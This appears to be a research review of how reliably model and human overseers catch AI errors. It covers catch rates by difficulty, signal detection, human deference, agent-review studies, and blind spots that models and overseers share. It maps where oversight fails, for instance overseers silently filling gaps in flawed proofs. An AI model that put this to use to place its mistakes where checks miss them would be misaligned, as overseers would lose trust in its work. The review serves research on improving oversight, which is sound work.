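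As a result, a better model can produce almost as many escaped errors as a worse one. Suppose the weak model errs on 40 percent of tasks and the overseer catches 68 percent of those errors, while the strong model errs on 15 percent and the overseer catches 17 percent of those. Escaped errors then make up 12.8 percent of the weak model's outputs and 12.5 percent of the strong model's. The better model's target catch rate falls here even though the tasks are the same, whereas in the previous section it fell because the model's remaining errors were on harder tasks.

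Zhou and colleagues found a milder version of this when they used GPT-4o to filter solutions to 181 mathematics problems. Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points afterwards.

This finding also makes the flat catch rate harder to interpret, because each difficulty group pools the errors of all 15 models. Strong models rarely fail on the easiest problems, so a larger share of the errors there must come from weak models, whose errors are easier to catch. The catch rate for any single model could rise or fall with difficulty even though the pooled rate stays flat. Calculating the covariance between one model's errors and the overseer's misses requires the rates for that model.

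### Newer overseers and harder problems

The 15 models are small or old by late-2026 standards. Nobody appears to have repeated the breakdown by difficulty with current models, but several groups have tested newer overseers on harder material, mostly mathematical proofs.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests overseers on leading models' solutions to very hard, open-ended problems. It contains 200 proofs for 80 problems from olympiads and similar competitions, with a label for every step. Barkallah and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini could identify about 90 percent of the wrong steps. This catch rate is high for errors on hard problems, partly because the labels count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, so one mistake can give the overseer several wrong steps to find. Barkallah and colleagues also ran the overseer up to eight times and flagged a step if any run did, which increases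 both catches and false alarms.

They then tried 100 research papers, which were longer and harder and contained 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. The overseer found significantly more errors when a model first rewrote each paper as self-contained modules and checked these one by one. The mathematics and the original errors were the same in both cases, so how easy a task is to check can depend on the form in which the overseer gets the answer.

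Newer overseers often do well on competition proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, compares automated grades for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad with the grades after human review and concludes that automated grading is accurate. But in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested 20 models on 48 solutions from the 2025 competition that contained seeded errors, and none agreed with the expert grades as closely as two experts agreed with each other. This result may not apply to the models' own mistakes, because the errors were seeded.

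Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested overseers on proofs that models had written and human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models' miss rates were on average 13.3 points higher than those of the leading models, while their false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues also read cases in which an overseer had accepted a flawed proof. The overseer commonly either repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, or supplied a missing argument itself and did not report the gap.

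Evidence on research-level proofs is scarcer. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a standard model overseer caught eight of ten invalid proofs. With so few proofs, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. The paper describes flawed proofs that make false claims, unfamiliar to the overseer, look rigorous and plausible.

These studies show that current models can catch most errors on some very hard problems, which is evidence against a simple rule that hard tasks are hard to check. They do not show how the catch rate changes between easy and hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifiers, comes closer. It reports that accuracy drops by about 20 points on hard items for general-purpose models and by about 8 for the best systems. But accuracy can fall because the overseer misses more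 errors, rejects more correct answers, or does both.

### Discrimination and the tendency to reject

An overseer can raise its catch rate by rejecting more answers overall, without getting any better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell them apart from the tendency to reject.

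Imagine that every answer strikes the overseer as more or less suspicious. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, and the overseer rejects any answer above a certain level. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong answers and for right ones. The *criterion*, written c, describes where the overseer sets the level for rejection. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of answer, both quantities follow from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

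d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A lower c means the overseer rejects more readily.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that the criterion can shift while discrimination stays about the same. They gave five model overseers 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that must meet several requirements. Each task had a correct version and a version with a seeded error, in which the restaurant broke one requirement, such as the budget. There was always a visible customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers then varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its recommendation.

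| Assistant's account of its checking | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |

The overseers rejected more correct recommendations when the account gave more detail. In about 60 percent of these false alarms, the overseer objected that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews removed this objection and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds, but three of the five overseers still rejected more correct recommendations as the account grew longer. The rejection rates of the other two, both Claude models, barely changed.

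The catch rate was already near 100 percent, so it had almost no room to rise, and small differences in d′ mean little. Chen and colleagues also varied the assistant's account while keeping the task the same. Their experiment therefore shows that the account can change an overseer's readiness to reject, but they did not test whether difficulty does.

Changing the instructions can have a similar effect. When Naik and colleagues used a prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading, miss rates fell close to zero for most models. But the models also rejected many more correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues point out that you can't tell from the low miss rates alone whether the overseers found the errors or just rejected most of the proofs.

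Some kinds of overseer also reject work more readily than others. *Checking the Checkers* cites a model overseer that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. In *VerifierBench* (2026), by contrast, 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents, and every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The share of valid solutions they accepted ranged from 21.1 to 70.2 percent.

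Difficulty can also change how lenient an overseer is. Iyengar describes model overseers that are lenient on easy software issues. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues, a correct fix scored higher than a wrong one 79 percent of the time across the whole benchmark, but 75 percent of the time when both fixes were for the same issue. Some of the apparent ability to tell correct fixes from wrong ones therefore came from differences between issues, which would not help a user choose between two fixes for one issue.

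In the results of Zhou and colleagues, the catch rate stayed roughly flat as problems got harder, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the false-alarm rate rose. Under the model, the two formulas then imply that d′ and c both fell. The overseers became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but kept catching a similar share of errors because they also rejected answers more readily.

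### A constant catch rate of 60 percent

Suppose an overseer catches 60 percent of the model's errors on easy and hard tasks alike. It checks 2,000 easy tasks, where the model gets 5 percent wrong and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, and 2,000 hard tasks, where the model gets 60 percent wrong and the false-alarm rate is 40 percent.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 1,200 |
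| Errors caught | 60 | 720 |
| Escaped errors | 40 | 480 |
| Correct answers accepted | 1,805 | 480 |
| All answers accepted | 1,845 | 960 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 2.2% | 50% |

If the miss rate is 40 percent on all tasks, the covariance between errors and misses is zero, and the simple forecast of 520 escaped errors (4,000 × 32.5 percent × 40 percent) is exactly right. But 480 of those 520 are on hard tasks, because the model makes more errors there. Escaped errors can therefore concentrate on hard tasks without any covariance. Even if hard tasks made up only a tenth of the pool, they would account for 57 percent of the escaped errors.

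Someone who relies on the accepted answers is in very different positions on the two kinds of task. An accepted easy answer is almost always right, while an accepted hard answer is as likely to be wrong as right. The odds that an accepted answer is wrong are:

odds after checking = odds before checking × miss rate / share of correct answers accepted

On easy tasks, the odds that an answer is wrong are 5 to 95 before checking, and the overseer's approval multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. On hard tasks, the odds are 60 to 40, and approval multiplies them by 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. Approval is therefore weaker evidence on hard tasks, but the model's higher error rate accounts for most of the difference in how often accepted answers are wrong. If the overseer's false-alarm rate had stayed at 5 percent on hard tasks and it had still caught 60 percent of errors, 39 percent of the accepted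 hard answers would be wrong.

If false alarms stayed at 40 percent, the overseer would have to catch about 99 percent of the errors on hard tasks to make accepted hard answers as reliable as accepted easy ones. A constant catch rate falls far short of this.

The constant rate also depends on users tolerating many false alarms. In this example d′ is 1.90 on easy tasks and 0.51 on hard ones, so the overseer keeps its catch rate at 60 percent only by rejecting 40 percent of the correct hard answers. Suppose users cannot redo that much good work and insist on a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on all tasks. With the same discrimination, the overseer would catch only about 13 percent of the errors on hard tasks. Its miss rate would rise from 40 percent on easy tasks to 87 percent on hard ones, making the covariance positive.

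## What happens when people check the answers

The model overseers in the previous section mostly kept their catch rate up on harder problems by rejecting more answers, both correct and incorrect. People do not seem to become more suspicious as problems get harder. They often accept an answer they cannot judge, especially if they have heard that the model is usually right.

### Five tasks from easy to hard

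Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied both how often language models err and how well people spot the errors, across a wide range of difficulty. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4. The error rates are therefore history, and the study left out models that use tools or elaborate reasoning. There were five kinds of task:

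| Task | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the most populous city within a given distance of another city | Obscurity of the other city |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings |
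| Transformations | Edit, reformat or extract information from a text | Length of the texts and amount of change |

The researchers converted each measure to a common scale from 0 to 100, using a survey in which people estimated how likely a person was to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scores 50. The scale measures how hard people expect a task to be, which was closely related to how often models failed it. Every model got fewer answers right as the score rose.

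Even so, the models made errors on the easiest tasks. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard tasks, and no model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60 percent of the easiest tasks right. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. The newer models also less often declined to answer than the oldest ones, and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

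In a second survey, participants, most of them not experts, marked models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a range of difficulty in which people rarely marked a wrong answer as correct, either because the model seldom erred there or because people caught its errors. They found one for easy additions and a wider one for anagrams, but none for the other three tasks. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the newer models have no such range, even at low difficulty.

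Anagrams are an exception because they are easy to check even when they are hard to solve. "Elmtweoascnednkg" scores 97 for difficulty, but anyone can confirm letter by letter that it spells "acknowledgements". Someone who doesn't know the region has no similarly easy way to check answers to the geography questions.

Participants did not reject more answers as tasks got harder, which is the study's most important finding for the covariance between errors and misses. They could recognise hard tasks, where the models made more errors, but they still often marked wrong answers as correct.

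Suppose a model gets 10 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones wrong. On the easy tasks, a person catches 70 percent of the errors and rejects 10 percent of the correct answers, so they reject 16 percent of all answers. If they also reject 16 percent of the answers to hard tasks, they can catch at most 27 percent of the errors, even if they never reject a correct answer. When errors become more common and rejections don't, the catch rate has to fall, unless the person couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones to begin with. These rates are invented, and the example ignores the option of answering "unsure".

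### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

The survey participants judged finished outputs, but in the first of two experiments in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people could question the model, GPT-3.5, before deciding, as in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers had already recorded the model's guess on every question, and gave each participant three questions it had guessed right and one it had guessed wrong. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

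On their own, participants got 55 percent of the answers right, barely better than chance. After talking to the model, they got 71 percent right, significantly below the 75 percent they would have scored by always adopting the model's guess. Splitting the answers by whether that guess was right shows where the difference came from. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the overall accuracy.

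| | Guess right | Guess wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 576 | 192 | 768 |
| Participant ended with the right answer | about 473 | 72 | about 545 (71%) |
| Always adopting the guess | 576 | 0 | 576 (75%) |

When the guess was wrong, participants ended with the right answer in 72 of 192 cases, or 38 percent. When the guess was right, they failed to end with the right answer in about 18 percent of cases. Right guesses were three times as common as wrong ones, so participants lost more right answers than they gained. Someone who always accepted the guess would have been more accurate, despite a catch rate of zero.

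The 38 percent figure overstates the catch rate. The researchers read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had argued for the right answer after guessing wrong earlier, so a participant could get these right by believing it. Twelve more successes came from other causes, such as prior knowledge, a slip in entering the answer or apparent luck. In the remaining 40, or 21 percent of the wrong guesses, participants had drawn contradictions out of the model, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both.

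On average, the conversation made participants more confident in the model's guess even when the guess was wrong, though less so than when it was right. It multiplied the odds they placed on the guess by an average of about 4.5 when the guess was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong.

Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. These participants were more accurate than the others when the guess was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73 percent, against 69 percent for the other group, but the planned test found no reliable benefit.

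### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the conversation experiment spent about seven minutes on a question and could not look anything up. The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* gave participants more time and let them look things up. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to work through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, the same two areas of law, and Lojban translation. For each one, participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 percent of the time. Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up.

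Participants without the list were 74 percent accurate, and those with it were 73 percent accurate. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after researching it. This also happened among later recruits, who earned $15 for each right answer. *Confirmation bias* attributes the increase to the bias in its title. Someone who already believes an answer looks for support, finds some of the explanation's claims confirmed, and takes this as evidence that the answer is right.

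Another possibility is that GPT-4 erred on misleading questions, where a little reading points most people to the wrong option whether or not they have seen a model's answer. To separate the two explanations, one would need to compare two groups researching the questions GPT-4 got wrong, one that saw its answers and one that did not.

The researchers did recruit ten people, outside the randomised experiment, who worked without any AI help. They averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 among participants who saw GPT-4's answers without the list. People who all adopted the same answers would get the same score, so that group's narrow spread is what one would expect if most of them kept close to GPT-4's answers.

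The two best of the ten got 43 and 42 of the 48 questions right, more than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 got 36 right, so these two, using a search engine, must have correctly answered at least seven and six of the 12 it got wrong. Because they were chosen for having the best scores, their results can't show that seeing the answers held the others back, but they do make it harder to blame the misses on impossible questions alone.

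### Why people with a model beat the model in 2022

Bowman and colleagues found that a person with a model outscored the model alone by about ten points. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses their data and finds that on the exam questions from MMLU, participants did worse when they talked longer with the assistant. In the original data, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who restarted the conversation to cross-examine the assistant were also less likely to be right. Neither pattern appeared on the reading task.

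One explanation is that participants answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the assistant's answer otherwise. This strategy would let a person with a model do better than either alone, even if the person had no skill at judging the model's arguments.

The data cannot establish that they did this. A hard question probably leads to both a longer conversation and a wrong answer, so the correlation might have appeared even if every message helped. The 2026 version of *Confirmation bias* concludes only that the strategy "likely contributed" to the positive result. It also says its null results apply only to the simple methods and settings tested.

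The participants' scores without the assistant fit this explanation, though. MMLU questions have four options, and participants alone got 57 percent right. If they either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about 43 percent of the answers. In the conversation experiment, questions had two options and participants alone got 55 percent right, so by the same calculation they knew about 10 percent and had far less knowledge of their own to add. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, participants in 2022 got feedback after each answer, which gave them more chance to learn the assistant's weaknesses.

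If people catch errors because they know things the model doesn't, the model's errors will be where checking is easy, and the catch rate will be high. That rate may drop as the model learns. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and accepts the model's answers to the other 60. An earlier model gets 30 questions wrong, including 18 that the person knows. A later model has learned most of what people commonly know and gets 12 wrong, including only 2 that the person knows.

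| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on questions the person knows (caught) | 18 | 2 |
| Errors on other questions (escaped) | 12 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 17% |
| Model alone, right answers | 70 | 88 |
| Person with model, right answers | 88 | 90 |

The person has the same knowledge in both cases and would miss 60 percent of errors spread evenly over the 100 questions. With the earlier model the person misses 40 percent of the errors, so the covariance between errors and misses is negative. With the later model the person misses 83 percent, and the covariance is positive. Applying the earlier model's 60 percent catch rate to the later model would predict about 5 missed errors instead of the actual 10.

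The catch rate falls in this example because the later model improved mostly on questions the person knows. If it had improved evenly across all questions, the catch rate would have stayed at 60 percent, but the person's advantage over the model would still have shrunk from 18 points to about 7, because there would be fewer errors to catch. So a shrinking advantage doesn't by itself show that oversight is getting worse.

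I think uneven improvement is the more likely case for general knowledge, since models learn from text and what many people know probably appears in a lot of it. It is less likely for things people rarely write down, such as what a particular user wants.

### Reviewing an agent's work

Many current models work as agents that carry out tasks in many steps, so a reviewer has to find an error in a record of actions much longer than an exam answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reviewing Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for the user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

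In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent failed to find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Participants noticed this in three of the six cases but still did not arrive at the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, although residency can affect the price.

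The errors were small slips in otherwise sensible work. An estimated ticket price is one line in a long record, but it changes the result. Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, and some decided not to check further even when they had doubts. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and trusted it anyway.

People noticed some of the errors they accepted. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes but considered five good enough. A count of accepted errors combines these cases with errors that nobody noticed, although only the unnoticed errors are evidence of how well the overseer can find mistakes.

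In the second study, participants judged an agent's finished work using one of three kinds of summary. Overall, they recognized 36 of 69 wrong outputs as wrong. The rate ranged from 39 percent with a flowchart of the agent's steps to 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart mostly showed the agent's plan, and a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

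The third study is the most useful for estimating a catch rate. Each participant reviewed eight tasks that the agent had completed using GPT-5, half of them incorrectly. Participants could use the browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task. They saw the agent's ordinary record for four tasks and a new interface for the other four, which listed requirements and assumptions and linked them to the evidence. The table combines the reported results with counts derived from them.

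| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average time when missing an error | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |

People caught 54 percent of the wrong outputs with each interface. The new interface helped them find errors faster, but it made those who missed an error more confident that the output was right. With only 24 wrong outputs in each condition, the study was too small to detect a modest difference in how many errors people caught.

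The agent made these errors itself rather than having them planted, so the study comes closer to measuring honest errors than many experiments do. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues preferred tasks whose answers nobody could confirm from a single screenshot, so the catch rate might be higher on ordinary tasks. The study did not compare easy tasks with hard ones.

Which parts participants checked may matter more than the overall rate. They often checked the parts whose correctness was clear, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. If agents seldom get arithmetic wrong and more often misjudge a source or overlook an option, reviewers who check this way spend their effort where there are few errors to find. The overseer who skims the easy answers and checks the hard ones carefully does the opposite.

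### Does oversight help most on unfamiliar data?

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that human oversight appeared to help most on unfamiliar material, the opposite of what we would expect if people check worst where they know least. In the study, AI agents using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out complete social science studies, from choosing a question to drafting a paper. In half of the 200 runs in the main experiment, the agents did everything. In the other half, the model did the reasoning, a fixed program prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a human investigator had to approve the research question, the method for inferring causes and the decision to publish.

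Three experts then looked for critical defects, and a run counted as a failure if its final output had one. The automatic version failed in 72 percent of runs and the supervised version in 16 percent. Zhu and colleagues used four datasets and estimated how familiar each was by counting the results for its name in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

| Dataset | PubMed results | Failures, automatic | Failures, supervised | Difference in points | Proportional reduction |
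|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 18,601 | 64% | 12% | 52 | 81% |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 15,772 | 72% | 16% | 56 | 78% |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 5,175 | 64% | 20% | 44 | 69% |
| Population registers from Qing-dynasty Liaoning | 2 | 88% | 16% | 72 | 82% |

Supervision lowered the failure rate by the most percentage points on the Qing-dynasty registers, but it removed almost the same proportion of failures there as on UK Biobank, the most familiar dataset. The drop was larger on the registers mainly because the automatic version failed more often there, in 22 of 25 runs compared with 16 of 25 on UK Biobank. With samples this small, that difference could be due to chance, and Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive.

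The proportional reduction is not a catch rate either, because the two versions produced different work. Many errors in the automatic version may never have arisen in the supervised one. A person who rejects an unworkable research question prevents every error that would have followed from it, and fixed code prevents mistakes in the statistics.

Some of the reduction did come from catching errors. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the investigator refused to publish because of a defect, since this kept the bad result from being published. In one such run, the agents studied how a Chinese health insurance scheme for rural residents affected inflammation, with city dwellers as the comparison group. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme. A standard test in the fixed code showed that they were diverging before the scheme began.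 The model's early drafts played this down, but later rounds of review treated it as serious, and the investigator refused to approve the paper.

The experts' ratings suggest that this happened fairly often. They judged the causal method inadequate in 35 of the 100 supervised runs, but only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 runs with an inadequate method therefore did not count as failures, presumably because an investigator stopped them. If so, investigators stopped at least 54 percent of the runs with an inadequate method. This figure is a rough inference, not a measured catch rate. Zhu and colleagues did not study how the investigators made their decisions, and a full account would also need the number of sound studies the investigators refused.

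In another 80 runs, Zhu and colleagues tested the human approvals and the fixed code separately. The failure rate was 70 percent with neither, 45 percent with human approvals alone, 35 percent with fixed code alone and 20 percent with both. Both seem to help, though each figure comes from only 20 runs. These runs used only the two Chinese health surveys, so they cannot show whether human approvals or fixed code accounted for most of the improvement on the Qing-dynasty registers, the least familiar data.

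The study shows that a well-placed human decision can prevent errors that the same person might not have found in a finished paper. This is consistent with the idea that people miss more errors on unfamiliar material. In the insurance case, the code also turned a hard-to-see problem into a failed test that the investigator could read.

### Knowledge, time and deference

People may miss an error because they lack the knowledge to recognise it, because they lack the time to look, or because they defer to the model when unsure. Difficulty can affect all three, but they call for different remedies. A simple model helps to separate them. Let k be the share of answers that an overseer can settle correctly, whether from knowledge or by checking. Let a be the chance that the overseer accepts an answer they cannot settle. Then:

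miss rate = (1 − k) × a

false-alarm rate = (1 − k) × (1 − a)

Lack of knowledge and lack of time both lower k, while deference raises a. Adding the two rates gives 1 − k, and dividing the miss rate by that sum gives a. Applied to the two experiments that give enough information, this yields:

| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | k | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with GPT-3.5 | 62% | 18% | 20% | 78% |
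| Agent review, ordinary record | 46% | 8% | 46% | 85% |
| Agent review, new interface | 46% | 0% | 54% | 100% |

On these estimates, people accepted at least three quarters of the answers they could not confirm or refute. Doing so makes sense if the model is usually right and the only goal is to get more answers right. But it lets through nearly all the errors that the overseer doesn't know enough to catch.

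The estimates assume that people can settle right and wrong answers equally often. If the model's errors fall on questions that are harder to judge, k is lower for wrong answers, and some of what looks like deference is a lack of knowledge. The agent-review estimates are also based on very few cases.

Lack of time seems to explain less of the problem in these experiments. People who missed an agent's error had spent about as long on the task as people who caught one. People who had 20 minutes for research, rather than 7 minutes of conversation, still did not exceed the model's accuracy, though the two experiments also differed in their models and participants. Neither study tested the effect of time directly by randomly giving some people more of it than others. More time would presumably help on a task like reading a long story, where the overseer can understand the evidence but hasn't reached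 it yet.

In the model, an overseer misses a larger share of errors on harder tasks even if they are no more deferential. Suppose they accept 80 percent of the answers they cannot settle, and can settle 90 percent of easy answers but only 20 percent of hard ones. Their miss rate is then 8 percent on easy tasks and 64 percent on hard ones. To keep it at 8 percent on hard tasks, they would have to accept only 10 percent of the answers they cannot settle, and would then reject 72 percent of the correct answers.

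Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found no such increase in suspicion. That finding and the high acceptance rates in the later experiments make it likely that people miss a larger share of errors on harder tasks when checking an answer requires solving the task. The direct evidence comes from non-experts judging answers from models of 2023 and earlier. Anagrams show that the rise isn't inevitable, because a person can tell whether nearly all of the answers are right, however hard the puzzle was.

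## Shared blind spots that difficulty does not explain

When checking an answer requires solving the task, difficulty can make a model and its overseer fail on the same tasks. But two tasks that are equally hard for most solvers can differ greatly in difficulty for a particular model and overseer. If the model and overseer both learned medicine from the same outdated textbook, they will make mistakes that equally able solvers avoid, and the overseer will accept the model's mistakes because it would have made them too.

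### The correlation left at fixed difficulty

Within a group of tasks that a typical solver is equally likely to fail, the model's error rate e(x) and the overseer's miss rate m(x) can still vary, because neither the model nor the overseer is a typical solver. The *correlation at fixed difficulty* is the correlation between the two rates within such a group. If it is positive, the overseer tends to miss more errors on the tasks the model gets wrong more often, even though those tasks are no harder for a typical solver than the rest of the group.

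Sorting tasks by difficulty separates this relationship from the effect of difficulty. Suppose a pool has 4,000 law and medicine tasks, other solvers find the two subjects equally hard at each level, and the model and the overseer both have outdated medical knowledge.

| | Easy, law | Easy, medicine | Hard, law | Hard, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model's error rate | 5% | 15% | 30% | 70% |
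| Overseer's miss rate | 10% | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Errors | 50 | 150 | 300 | 700 |
| Escaped errors | 5 | 45 | 90 | 630 |

The model makes 1,200 errors and the overseer's average miss rate is 40 percent, so the simple forecast is 480 escaped errors. Using separate miss rates of 20 percent for easy tasks and 60 percent for hard ones raises the forecast to 640. The actual number is 770. Difficulty therefore accounts for 160 of the 290 extra escaped errors, and the shared weakness in medicine accounts for the other 130. The target catch rate is 36 percent, compared with 60 percent on the simple forecast and 47 percent after allowing for difficulty.

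This separation depends on how researchers measure difficulty. If the classes are too broad, differences in difficulty within a class will look like a shared blind spot. Researchers can make the opposite mistake if they measure difficulty by how often other models fail. If those models learned from the same outdated textbook, they will fail the medical questions too, and the shared blind spot will look like difficulty.

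### Where shared blind spots come from

Models trained on much the same text can lack the same facts. Models from one family have even more in common because they usually share a design and much of their later training. A misconception that appears often enough in books and on websites can reach every developer's models and the people who oversee them. Sometimes both the models and their overseers miss a requirement because nobody wrote it down.

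Zietsman (2026) tested the last case on a very small scale by planting one bug in each of five short programs. Each bug broke a convention from a specialised field, and four AI reviewers each looked for it five times without a specification. One program swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, which should be 30 and 45 minutes. Gemini caught this in all five runs, and the other three reviewers never did. Claude's reviews gave the swapped figures as the official rule. Another program broke a medical coding rule that codes for external causes can't serve as the principal diagnosis. All four reviewers missed that bug every time.

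In an earlier round, Claude had caught five textbook bugs in every run, so it wasn't simply bad at reviewing code. Reviewers from the same model family didn't have identical blind spots either. Amazon Q, which runs on an Anthropic model, missed a bug in a check of ship numbers in all five runs, while Claude always caught it.

Because the bugs were planted, the experiment doesn't show that a model would have made these mistakes. The fuel program comes closest to showing this, since a model that gives the swapped figures as the rule would probably write them into its own code. The two bugs also need different remedies. A reviewer from another family was enough to catch the fuel error, but none of the four would have caught the coding error without being told the rule.

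### When two models choose the same wrong answer

Much larger datasets exist for multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took models' answers from two public leaderboards, Helm and Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
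|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement if wrong choices were random | 33% | 13% |
| Average agreement when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |

Differences in failure rates can't produce this result by themselves. Two models that chose at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time, whether the question was easy or hard. The models must therefore choose some wrong options more often than others. Anyone answering the questions might favor the same options, though. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for differences in difficulty and treats all wrong options as equally far from the truth.

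Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, with other factors held equal. Models with the same base architecture agreed nearly 8 points more often on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more. On Helm, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. Choosing a checker from another company therefore removes only part of the problem, and a highly accurate checker may share more of a highly accurate model's remaining mistakes.

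Agreement on wrong answers matters most for an overseer that solves the problem and compares results. The overseer in an earlier example gets 70 percent of four-option questions wrong. The average agreement found on Helm would raise its chance of accepting a particular wrong answer from about 23 to 42 percent. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, especially models from the grader's company.

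### Adjusting for accuracy and for difficulty

Simply counting how often two models give the same answer would make any two accurate models look alike, because they agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

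Expected agreement is how often two models with the observed accuracies would agree if they were independent and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each 80 percent accurate on four-option questions, it is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 75 percent of questions, their similarity is 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a negative score means they agree less often. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also captures cases where two models choose different answers but nearly agree.

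This formula adjusts for average accuracy but not for variation in difficulty. Suppose both models get every question right in the easy half of a test and 60 percent right in the hard half, and that they answer each question independently. They will agree on 70.7 percent of questions and score 0.15 even though they share no blind spot. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in separately written programs.

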